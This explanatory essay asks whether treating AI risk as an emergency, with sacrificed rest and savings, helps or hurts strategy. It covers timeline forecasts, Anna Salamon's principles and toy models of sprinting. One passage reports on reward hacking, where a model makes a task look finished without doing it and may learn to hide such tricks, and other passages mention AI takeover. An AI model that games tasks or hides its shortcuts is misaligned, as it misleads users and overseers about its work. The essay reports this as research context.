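# Emergency mode and the quality of strategy in AI risk work

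## What does it mean to treat AI risk as an emergency?

AI risk work is the attempt to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Technical researchers study how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, a problem called alignment. Others test models for dangerous abilities, forecast AI progress, draft laws or campaign for a slowdown. They work in AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits, and often move between them. Paul Christiano, for example, led alignment at OpenAI, then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Many people in the field belong to one of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism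 is a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. The rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong, began with an interest in better reasoning and took up AI risk early.

People in both communities often call AI risk an emergency, and some have lived for years as though they were in one. Critics, many of whom also worry about AI, argue that this uses up people's spare time and energy, narrows their attention and worsens their strategy. Defenders reply that the danger may be very close and that acting quickly is worth these drawbacks.

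### How fast AI is moving

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or danger. Forecasters who name different years are often forecasting different levels.

Many AI timelines grew shorter in the autumn of 2026, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica points out that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the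 benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence here means AI that outdoes the best people at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its numbers within days. In its new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By their rough definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers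 than give up its AI, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world instead. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

Other informed people expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power might keep finding more efficient ways to do AI research, each improvement helping with the next, until ten years of progress took six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too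 thin to support high confidence in it.

Larger panels give even later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The institute's standard for AGI was demanding. It required a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The survey closed in May 2026, before the autumn's news.

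Recent experience gives some reason to discount the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though the result still awaited formal validation in October. By then AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd also notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. The deadline that worries people concerns models later than those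 of mid-2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

Anyone who rearranges their life around an AI timeline is also relying on a forecast that can move by years within a few months. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Earlier in the year Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November Patel expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains the change. Single dates can also mislead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that popularized 2027 as a date, used the year its authors thought most likely,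 but their median estimates were later.

### Four things in one word

In ordinary use, an emergency is a danger so serious and pressing that people drop what they are doing and set aside the usual rules to deal with it. The word combines high stakes, a near deadline, a known remedy and a suspension of normal rules. Suspending the rules is a decision, and whether it is a good one depends on the other three, which are features of the situation.

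A house fire has all four. Lives are at risk, the deadline is minutes away, everyone knows to get out and call the fire department, and people drop whatever they were doing. Suspending normal life does little harm because the emergency is over by morning.

A cancer diagnosis is a less clear-cut emergency. The stakes are as high for the patient, but the deadline may be weeks or many years away, and while some cancers need only routine surgery, others have no effective treatment. Patients clear their calendars for treatment, but they also have good reason to seek a second opinion, since the wrong treatment wastes time and harms their health. Treatment can also last so long that they have to keep managing work, money and family alongside it.

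Early in a pandemic, infections can double every few days, so delay does great harm. Some remedies, such as isolating the sick, are available at once, while a vaccine may have to be invented. Governments suspend normal rules on a huge scale. During Covid-19, some suspensions lasted many months, and the harm from closed schools and postponed medical care grew over that time. Even if a measure is clearly right for three weeks, governments therefore need to justify it again if it continues into a second year.

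With AI risk the stakes are, if anything, higher. Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if development continues at full speed, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The deadline may also be near, since Christiano estimated in Patel's interview that there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. That leaves a two in three chance that the year passes without it, in which case people would still have to get through the next year.

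The comparison with a fire fails because AI risk has no known remedy. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. A slowdown comes closest to a remedy, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and there is no established procedure for bringing a pause about. Some attempts to help may also backfire. In an earlier essay, *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to reduce the danger end up, by default, making the systems more capable.

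The stakes and the deadline can both be real without settling how people should live. When people know the remedy, they mainly lack effort, and dropping everything else supplies it. People still searching for a remedy also need good judgment, and it is much less obvious whether suspending normal life improves their judgment or damages it.

### Saying it and living it

Emergency framing means describing a problem as an emergency, in public or within a group, regardless of what people then do. Emergency mode is a way of living and working in which people put off ordinary needs, wider interests and review because they believe one problem is urgent.

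*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, is a recent example of framing AI risk as an emergency. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. "We are running out of time," Mowshowitz writes, but then allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Anna Salamon, a long-standing figure in the rationalist community, describes people acting in emergency mode in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*. Various people had told Salamon that they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". Salamon responded by looking for principles about which changes make sense.

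People can put concrete plans on hold. In the essay of advice, Mowshowitz answers worried readers who ask whether to save for retirement, run up debts they never expect to repay, or have children. He advises them to save, to avoid debt apart from a mortgage, and to have the children. A normal future may still arrive, and people who have staked everything against it will find it hard to admit a mistake. Not saving has a precedent in the staff of the RAND Corporation, the American research institute that planned for nuclear war, who famously paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live to use them.

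Mowshowitz uses emergency framing and also argues against emergency mode, and the two positions are consistent. But part of his advice is now less persuasive. He reasoned that even the most extreme timelines, which then put doom within the decade, left enough years for debt and exhaustion to harm people. That argument is weaker against someone who expects the decisive events next year.

The mode can also occur without the framing. A company hurrying to release a model before its rival does may put off rest and review without anybody calling the situation an emergency. Sometimes the two occur together on a small scale. Lifland and colleagues open their November forecast by explaining that they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent, and that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. Giving up review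 for speed could well be right for a forecast that might affect decisions within weeks, but it would do more harm if a whole field did it every month for ten years.

### Why the framing appeals to altruists

Effective altruists readily treat AI risk as an emergency because many of them already see the ordinary state of the world as one. About 14,000 children die every day, most of them from causes that medicine could prevent. People slaughter around 80 billion land animals a year, most after miserable lives on factory farms. Someone who takes these numbers to heart, and who doesn't think a death matters less for being far away, will find it strange that everyone carries on as usual, and may see effective altruism as simply a proportionate response. To them, AI risk is another emergency, with larger stakes and a date after which help may come too late.

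People who call child mortality an emergency are referring mostly to the stakes. It has no single deadline, because children die every day, and cheap remedies for much of it have existed for decades. It will also outlast any one person's burst of effort. Suspending normal rules is bearable in a fire because the fire ends, so it is a poor response to a problem that lasts this long. An altruist who accepts the word "emergency" because of the stakes can end up suspending normal rules too, without having decided that this would help.

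### The critics' chain

The case against emergency mode is a claim about causes and effects, and it has five links:

1. People believe that a deadline is near.
2. Because they believe it, they spend their slack, the spare time, money, energy and options that keep constraints from dictating what they do.
3. With their slack gone, their attention narrows to the urgent problem and whatever seems to bear on it directly.
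4. Narrower attention gives them worse strategy. They overlook better options, or fail to notice that a plan is doing harm.
5. The loss from worse strategy outweighs the extra work they get done.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. People can believe in a near deadline and still take vacations and pay into their pensions. They can work very long hours for a while and still think broadly. Focusing on one thing may even improve strategy, if it is the right thing. Or strategy may suffer, but too little to matter.

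Whether extra work makes up for lost quality is partly a matter of arithmetic. If emergency mode adds 25% to the hours people work, a 20% fall in the value of each hour cancels the gain (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and a larger fall means they achieve less than before. The result also depends on when the deadline comes. A team that exhausts itself over six months loses little if those months settle everything, but a great deal if the important decisions fall in 2035. A critic can therefore accept that people sincerely, and even reasonably, believe in short timelines and still dispute how they act on that belief. The calculation also applies only if the work does some good, since more hours of work that is harmful on balance add to the harm.

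Each link in the chain needs to be tested separately. Experiments on scarcity and time pressure provide evidence about attention and judgment, and studies of organizations under threat provide evidence about strategy. Finding out whether the whole chain has ever occurred in AI risk work requires looking at the field's own history.

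## When does an emergency justify giving up normal life?

In her July 2022 post, Salamon made the answer depend on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it, rather than on the size of the danger.

### Borrowing from the future

Many ways of getting more done today leave a person less able to work later. Salamon lists skipping meals, sleep, exercise and leisure, neglecting the house, running up credit card debt and calling in favors from friends. She describes this as borrowing from the future, so it matters when the consequences arrive. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may do well to work through the night, but someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping normally, because the tiredness will hit within a day or two, when most of the work still lies ahead.

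Losing sleep harms people within days, neglecting health and friendships harms them over months or years, and failing to save for a pension harms them after decades. A near deadline therefore doesn't justify suspending everything at once. A person who expects the decisive events within a year has some reason to save less for old age, but little reason to sleep less. People in the field now plan on that scale. *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk* (Kendiukhov, 2026) mentions that a recent LessWrong post about adjusting to one-year AGI timelines prompted a lot of discussion.

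### The accurate-map condition

General-purpose capacity means the health, skills, friendships, knowledge and trust that help with many problems, including unforeseen ones. People build much of it without trying, when nothing is urgent, by reading widely, taking up crafts, improving their homes and making friends. Salamon accepts that it can make sense to sacrifice some of this capacity if people understand accurately what would solve the problem. Her example is a homeowner who will lose the house unless the mortgage gets paid. Long hours in a mind-numbing job may leave the homeowner duller, but they reliably cover the payments. Without such an understanding, she argues, people should mostly keep their general capacities, even if the problem is very important and the deadline is close, because those capacities are more likely to help than whatever people would gain by giving them up.

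As an invented example, suppose that ten remedies look equally promising but only one will work. A year of narrow, exhausting work on one of them is worth 10 if it is the right one and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth 1. A year of building broad skills is worth 2 whichever remedy is right, so it is the better choice. If the chance of picking the right remedy were 50%, the narrow year would be worth 5 on average, making it the better choice by far. Raising the stakes multiplies all of these values by the same factor, so it doesn't change which year is better. The example leaves out that a community can divide the remedies among its members. That is a good reason for some people to specialize even when they can't tell which remedy will work, but they can do so without wearing themselves out.

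Salamon would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period for AI came in only a couple of years, or in more than thirty. She was more confident that nobody accurately understood how to make advanced AI safe. She concluded that most people who were burning themselves out on a particular path might contribute at least as much, even within five years, by building general capacities. She based this more on that lack of understanding than on long timelines, so forecasts of an earlier dangerous period would refute it only if they came with better knowledge of what to do.

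The useful capacities she lists include trust in one another's words, integrity under pressure, scientific and engineering skill, and practice at finishing projects of any kind, such as films, books or buildings. She also includes machine-learning skills, but notes that these are in tension with her wish for slower AI progress.

### Wake-up calls

An emergency can also improve someone's life. Salamon had heard that a brush with death sometimes puts people in touch with what matters to them, and she suspected that some people are drawn to AI risk hoping for a similar effect. Someone affected this way might find the courage to try new things, face a conflict they had avoided, or attempt research that could surprise them. These changes build the long-term capacity that borrowing from the future uses up.

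A wake-up call and borrowing can both look from the outside like a sudden rearrangement of life around AI, so Salamon suggests watching how people live. After a wake-up call, people tend to keep their homes in a state that suits them, exercise, study, and reject comfortable excuses more readily than before. People who are borrowing may live on stimulants in a house nobody would want to live in. They have no time for exercise or textbooks, and too little energy to get interested in anything new.

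A real case can be partly a wake-up call and partly borrowing. *Dying with Whimsy*, a personal essay, treats short timelines as a reason to stop putting life off until after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. That is close to Salamon's wake-up call. But its author also now regards saving for early retirement and not burning bridges as overdone, and a person who abandons those habits is borrowing if the world carries on.

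### An engineer and an intern

An engineer at an AI company might find that the monitoring system for a new model misses one kind of dangerous request. The engineer knows which code to change, a test will show whether the change worked, and the model will be released in a week. Both of Salamon's conditions hold, so it is reasonable to skip the gym, cancel dinner and ask a colleague for a favor. Staying up all night on the first day would still be a mistake, since the engineer has to write careful code for the rest of the week, but it might make sense on the last day. If another fix then falls due every week, the engineer should plan as if the emergency will last a year.

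A graduate might take whatever machine-learning internship is available "because of AI risk" and give it every waking hour. Salamon had seen effective altruists burn themselves out on internships like this, and thought the sacrifice made no sense. No deadline falls within the internship. Its benefits depend on a long series of uncertain steps, in which it has to teach the right skills, the skills have to lead to a safety job, and the job has to involve an approach that works. It could also lead to a career in making AI more capable. The internship may still be a good idea, since machine-learning skills are on Salamon's list. The mistake is to sacrifice health, friendships and curiosity for it, because the graduate will need them to notice a better path.

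*Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, 2026) describes trying to break into AI safety from a region with little access to its networks, and repeatedly mistaking signs of poor mental health for failures of discipline. Because timelines seemed short, makataomu put off writing this warning for about six months.

### Objections in the comments

Rob Bensinger, another long-standing rationalist, liked the post but objected to treating AI and daily life as separate realms. Parents want their children to live long and happy lives, and whether that happens may depend mostly on how the arrival of advanced AI goes, so reducing AI risk is also a way of looking after one's family. Bensinger also thought that many people need nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking.

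Salamon agreed that there is only one world, but doubted that people can always plan as if they believed it. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait until after the singularity, because timelines seemed short and she thought she could contribute to AI safety. She examined her feelings carefully and consulted people around her, most of whom thought the decision was sound, both then and a few years later. She still fell into what she describes as a bleached-out depression, in which it was hard to care about anything and easier to go through the motions of trying. Bensinger found her account persuasive about having children. It is one person's explanation of her own depression, and she says the connection was hard to perceive directly, but it suggests that someone can decide carefully to give up a deep personal goal and still misjudge how that will affect their work.

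Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defended risking burnout more directly, though with little confidence. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire for alignment work if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Their best option might be to try the 60 hours and leave the field for good if they burn out. This is especially plausible if work done now is worth much more than work done later, when many more people will have joined.

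Salamon agreed that the argument would hold if safety depended on one engineering project and each person mattered for only a year or two. But in 2022, she replied, no single project was most of what mattered. New engineers could expect to be more productive after two years, which would roughly offset the growth of the field. The work was also so confused that it needed people who noticed when a project had stopped making sense, and she expected people averaging 35 hours a week to notice this more often. She had made the mistake herself. In 2009 she thought she could cut corners because she had to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years. After that, she believed, so many others would have joined that her part would be negligible, but thirteen years later she still thought it counted.

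Events since then support Salamon's view of the years after 2022. An engineer who started that summer and permanently burned out in 2024 would have missed the period when AI models became capable enough for much of today's safety research. Shlegeris's steep discount is now easier to defend, at least for those who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But AI has also changed what an extra hour of human work adds. Kendiukhov keeps a queue of tasks ready for AI agents so that no paid computing time goes unused, and some of the agents' findings have appeared in published papers. If agents carry out more of the work, people contribute more by choosing and checking it, and long hours help less with those tasks.

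Ben Pace, who was also active on LessWrong, wrote that much of daily life builds neither general nor specialized capacity. In Pace's view, people see friends, send messages and watch videos because it feels good or raises their status. If so, people lose less by cutting those hours than Salamon supposes. Another commenter, steven0461, asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could reduce AI risk more than an extra hour of thinking about AI risk. Salamon did not answer either point directly, and the second identifies a gap in her case. Her principle shows why broad capacities are useful when people understand their situation poorly, but not that any particular hobby builds them.

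Her best evidence is that several people had told her that after they became worried about AI, they could no longer pursue serious hobbies or enjoy an idle afternoon with friends, even when they set aside days for it. When asked for numbers, she could easily recall five people who had said something like this unprompted, and she suspected it in about 20 more. This shows that it happens, but not how often. The cause is also uncertain. A commenter, Laura B, pointed out that people in this community are prone to depression anyway and might have neglected themselves whatever they worked on.

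Pace blamed burnout on poor working conditions, such as heavy pressure with little power or support, and on unfulfilled promises of community. Salamon replied that she had heard people justify leaving poor conditions in place by saying that the AI emergency left managers no time to improve them. If that is common, the emergency can lead to burnout even in people who never personally accepted it.

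### Why the label spreads

In a later review of the post, Pace admitted to finding emergencies attractive. In a fire there is no uncertainty or awkwardness, every move feels forced, and nobody has to take responsibility for weighing hard tradeoffs. This appeal is strongest for people who face many open choices without an accurate understanding of their situation. Calling it an emergency can relieve their discomfort without helping them find the right choice.

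Pace also credited the post and its comments with showing how the label spreads. Anyone who convinces others that their issue is an emergency gets a lot of attention and action at once, so people have a reason to use the word whether or not it fits. Salamon, in a passage she cut from the post and published as a comment, compared such messages to chain letters, which survive because readers pass them on. She recommends that when someone says an emergency requires a specific action from you, you treat the claim a little like a request for money. She adds that none of this makes a particular claim false, and that the only way to find out whether it is true is to examine the danger itself.

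Recent events support both halves of that advice. In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety, and fear of AI spread far beyond the industry. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this partly to fear being a simple story that people cannot look away from, but also thinks the public was readier to listen because the stakes had visibly risen during the year. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suspected that talk of AI doom seems to keep rising but actually repeats in a loop, and proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels much like 2025. METR's measurements of faster AI research are the kind of evidence people can use to distinguish such a loop from a real change.

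### Staying ready

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had reached a similar position for different reasons. *Call to Vigilance* (Karnofsky, 2021) took the place of the usual call to action at the end of his series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, but saw too many open questions about which actions would help and which would do harm. He therefore asked readers not to rush to "do something", but to take whatever actions seemed robustly good and otherwise prepare to act later by learning about AI, moving toward relevant careers and getting to know others who shared the concern.

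Karnofsky's preparation is narrower than Salamon's. It is easy to see how learning about AI might help with AI risk, so steven0461's question about Egyptology is a weaker objection to it. But people who all prepare in the same few fields may be unprepared if the problem requires something else.

In his 2023 advice to the worried, Mowshowitz urges people to stay sane, healthy and financially intact in case they later get a chance to make an unusually large difference. Even retirement savings serve this purpose, because in the United States an owner can empty a retirement account early in about a week, for a 10% penalty plus tax, and use the money in an AI crisis. He also thinks that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or perhaps a month and then feels empty, and that people who do it lose the ability to relate to everyone else.

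In a later comment, Mowshowitz wrote that the core messages still seemed true but that the essay needed an update. A reader replied that its opening, which says AI progress might run out, no longer seemed to fit.

### Are the maps still poor?

Karnofsky now thinks the situation he described in 2021 has reversed. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, he recalls that he wrote a call to vigilance because he had no actions to offer. At the time, alignment researchers did mostly conceptual work, and nobody could tell whether it was succeeding. He now lists 39 projects with clear goals, in which people "know if [they] solved it". Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in the view that useful safety work is available there, but many of the projects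 are open to people elsewhere.

One example concerns reward hacking, in which a model makes a task look finished without doing what the user wanted. To avoid teaching the model to disobey, developers can tell it during training that such tricks are fine, and tell it the opposite when people use it. According to Karnofsky, this apparently works to some extent, and researchers can measure whether the tricks become rarer. He also recognized that a model might only have learned to hide them. In 2025 he thought models were still unreliable and weak enough that researchers would notice this. That becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable.

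The wider field has the same gap between finishing a task and making AI safer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists results and standing criticisms for many of the dozens of lines of research it covers. For unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, it lists 18 recent outputs and a critique that existing tests are inconclusive. A researcher can therefore complete a well-defined project and still not know whether the knowledge is gone. The review also found no public alignment plan at OpenAI.

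Researchers also disagree about how much work remains. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the field is 10% to 20% done, but it also treats the problem's difficulty as unknown and as a main reason experts disagree so widely about the danger. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, September 2026) reported that some researchers thought safety measures were falling behind the race for more capable systems.

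Salamon's premise therefore needs to be assessed separately for individual tasks and for the overall strategy. People understand individual tasks much better than they did in 2022, but they still have a poor understanding of which tasks, taken together, would make superintelligence safe. More people are now in the engineer's position for a week or a month at a time, and Salamon's principles allow them to borrow from the future for that long. Those principles do not justify years of sacrifice for a research program that may turn out to be the wrong one.

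Better-defined work may reduce the need to give up normal life. Karnofsky describes something close to an ordinary job, with a boss, a supportive organization and regular feedback, and he thinks most people would find it healthier than the old kind of safety work. People outside the field can also help part-time. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) sets out seven projects for members of the public who cannot switch careers, on the theory that governments would act if voters cared enough.

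## What is the case for speed, rough work and personal sacrifice?

An ordinary job in AI safety, or a few evenings a month of campaigning, makes sense if there is time for the effort to add up. People who argue for urgency doubt that there is. They judge a plan by what it can achieve before AI makes the important decisions instead of humans, and many plans that look sensible over a whole career achieve nothing by that standard.

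### Work that comes too late

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024) makes the case most plainly, arguing that the only tasks that matter are those that people must finish before AGI arrives, since "AGI can do the rest." Nikola Jurkovic, who had led workshops on short timelines, expected AGI by the end of 2027, meaning AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In the post's scenario, people still do most of the research inside AI companies in 2025 and 2026, AI agents do most of it from 2027, and by the end of 2028 people can no longer contribute to the technical side.

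The practical advice is to "speedrun everything". Someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant machine-learning company to earn the credentials for a job at a leading one should consider applying to the leading one now. Researchers outside the companies should multiply a project's importance by the chance that a company will use the results.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence even earlier, at perhaps early 2028. The paper argues that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment during the final acceleration, only a pause or a much slower pace within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety have plans that are unlikely to produce results by then, and should switch to lobbying the AI companies, the state of California or, if a severe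 enough incident creates an opening, the federal government. If Jurkovic's dates are right, a doctorate that ends in 2031 would probably finish after superintelligence arrives.

Late work may still have some value, however. Nesov, in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, points out that when AI systems take over alignment research, people will have to tell them what to work on. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could then serve as instructions. This gives a theorist good reason to continue a slow program. The reasoning applies much less to lobbying, because a half-finished campaign for a law leaves little that anyone can pick up later.

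### The final stretch

*How do we prepare for final crunch time* (Tyre, 2021) considers the possibility that most alignment work might happen in the last few months or years before the deadline. It concludes that the main job until then is to equip the people who will be working in that period. They will need positions close to the newest AI systems and knowledge they won't have time to acquire later. They will also have to learn radically new tools every month or so, and stay steady enough to make hard decisions while frightened.

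Tyre warns against overwork. Ambitious people often keep working past the point where another hour does more harm than good. Those who notice this tend to rest just enough to keep functioning, which is still less than they need to get the most done. Tyre wants people to find their best amount of rest by experiment, before the final stretch begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, once wondered whether to take two days off between research days, because the research seemed better after two days of rest.

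Tyre proposes only one kind of all-out effort, a rehearsal that would use up money without harming researchers' health. For a week or a month each year, they would try to get as much done as possible regardless of expense, for instance by paying an assistant to be on hand whenever they wanted to talk a problem through.

If the most valuable work comes last, sprinting too early is a mistake even when the deadline is real, because people will be exhausted just as their work starts to matter most. They therefore need to know when the final stretch has begun. A commenter on the essay asked who would decide this, and worried that without an agreed procedure people would waste much of that time arguing about whether to start.

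### Where one person counts most

Someone who thinks a near deadline is unlikely could still have reason to plan for it, if their work would matter more in that case. A commenter told Jurkovic that with AGI so close, nobody could shift the outcome by more than about 0.1%. Jurkovic replied that a near deadline may make the problem harder to influence but also makes it more neglected, so each extra person adds a larger share of the total effort. The danger is probably also greater if AI arrives suddenly, so there is more of it to reduce.

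Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, tests this reasoning in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The paper compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It weighs the greater neglectedness of the earlier scenario against two advantages of the later ones, in which people would understand the problem better and have more resources. Forethought estimates that effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between two and six times their size over the eight years from 2027 to 2035.

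Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the world that avoids it goes well. Two people at Forethought separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. One rated the 2035 world 29% better than the 2027 one, and the other rated it 54% better, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They call these numbers guesses and say a slightly different model could reverse the ranking.

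On these figures, and ignoring how likely each date is, a person should plan for 2027 rather than 2035 if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 world. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. It advises funders to plan for the later date, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars in two years. The argument from neglectedness is strongest for people who are already good at the work, because a graduate who needs three years of training could not help in the 2027 world.

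### A sprint against a steady pace

An invented model shows what such arguments must establish to justify exhausting oneself. A steady worker produces 1 unit of useful work a year. A sprinter produces 1.3 units in the first year but is then worn out and produces 0.8 units in each later year. If the deadline is T years away, where T is at least 1, the steady worker produces T units and the sprinter produces 1.3 + 0.8(T − 1). The sprinter is ahead only if the deadline is less than 2.5 years away. The last column of the table shows a sprinter who has one weak year and then recovers completely.

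| Years to the deadline | Steady worker | Sprinter who never recovers | Sprinter who recovers after one weak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10.1 |

If the deadline is equally likely to be 2 or 10 years away, the sprinter who never recovers can expect to complete 5.3 units of work and the steady worker 6.0. Sprinting gains only 0.1 units if the deadline is 2 years away and loses 1.5 if it is 10, so a unit of work would have to count 15 times as much in the 2-year case for the two approaches to be equal. If units count the same in both cases, the chance of a 2-year deadline would have to be about 94%.

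A factor of 15 is a lot for neglectedness to account for. When Forethought published its note in January 2026, its 2027 and 2035 worlds were about 2 and 10 years away. Because it rates the later future as better, a unit of work in the 2027 world would have to reduce the risk of takeover by roughly 19 to 23 times as much to be worth 15 times as much overall. Forethought suggests only that some people can exceed a factor of 1.5. A closer deadline makes sprinting much easier to justify. If the near date is 1 year away instead of 2, the sprinter gains 0.3 units in that world, and the required factor falls from 15 to 5.

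The sprinter who recovers after one weak year stays ahead at every deadline, by 0.1 units from the end of the second year onward. A second weak year would leave them 0.1 units behind for good, if the deadline is at least three years away. The result also depends on the size of the first-year gain. If long hours add only 0.2 units, as they might if Tyre is right about overwork, a single weak year cancels the whole benefit.

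Whether sprinting is worthwhile can therefore depend more on how quickly the person recovers than on when AGI arrives. People in the field revise their estimates of that date every few months, but their evidence about recovery is mostly scattered testimony, such as Salamon's account of depression. The model also treats all work as equally valuable. If only work in the final year counts, someone who starts sprinting two years before the deadline contributes less than a steady worker (0.8 units compared with 1.0), even though the deadline was near.

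### Dates that move

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people have to plan for a range of dates. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), tlevin, thought people in the field rely too much on a single median year. The post recommends choosing work that is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as campaigning for a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, calls a plan bad if it assumes the decisive events will come after 2027, and equally bad if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback. A year of all-out effort passes this test if the person can still work well afterwards.

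Jurkovic's own forecast for AGI moved back two years and then returned to roughly where it started. In December 2024 the median was the end of 2027. In February 2026 Jurkovic changed it to the end of 2029, explaining that the quantitative predictions for 2025 had been a bit too optimistic about AI progress and that AI had affected the real world less than expected. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Jurkovic moved it back to about the end of 2027. Someone who had spent their savings because of the first forecast would have had reason to regret it by February, though less reason by November. The original scenario also had the US government taking something close to control of the leading companies in late 2026, but at that point Jurkovic was still looking for ways to persuade a government to act.

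Earlier deadlines have also passed, including the one that led Salamon to cut corners in 2009. This is a reason to discount new ones, but the recent record suggests doing so only modestly. Todd found that what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for a one-year forecast, the event would happen in one to three years, a range that includes the model's 2.5-year threshold.

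Advocates of urgency can reasonably reply to the point about uncertainty that people should give extra weight to the chance that AGI arrives soon, even if they think it less likely. If AGI is ten years away, governments, philanthropists and other institutions will have time to notice the danger and spend money on it, and Forethought thinks the world is then more likely to cope without today's small community. There would also be time to train a replacement for anyone who burns out by 2028, which there wouldn't be if AGI arrived in 2027.

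The answer is weaker if the replacements depend on the people who are now burning out. Forethought expects more resources later partly because current researchers will train new ones. The answer is also weaker for people who campaign for a pause, because a pause would push the deadline back, as Mowshowitz notes. A campaigner who wins one within a year will be needed during the extra time.

### Who suffers from delay

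An altruist may hurry for the simpler reason that people suffer when help comes late. About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. Taking a weekend off can seem impossible to justify when so many lives are at stake.

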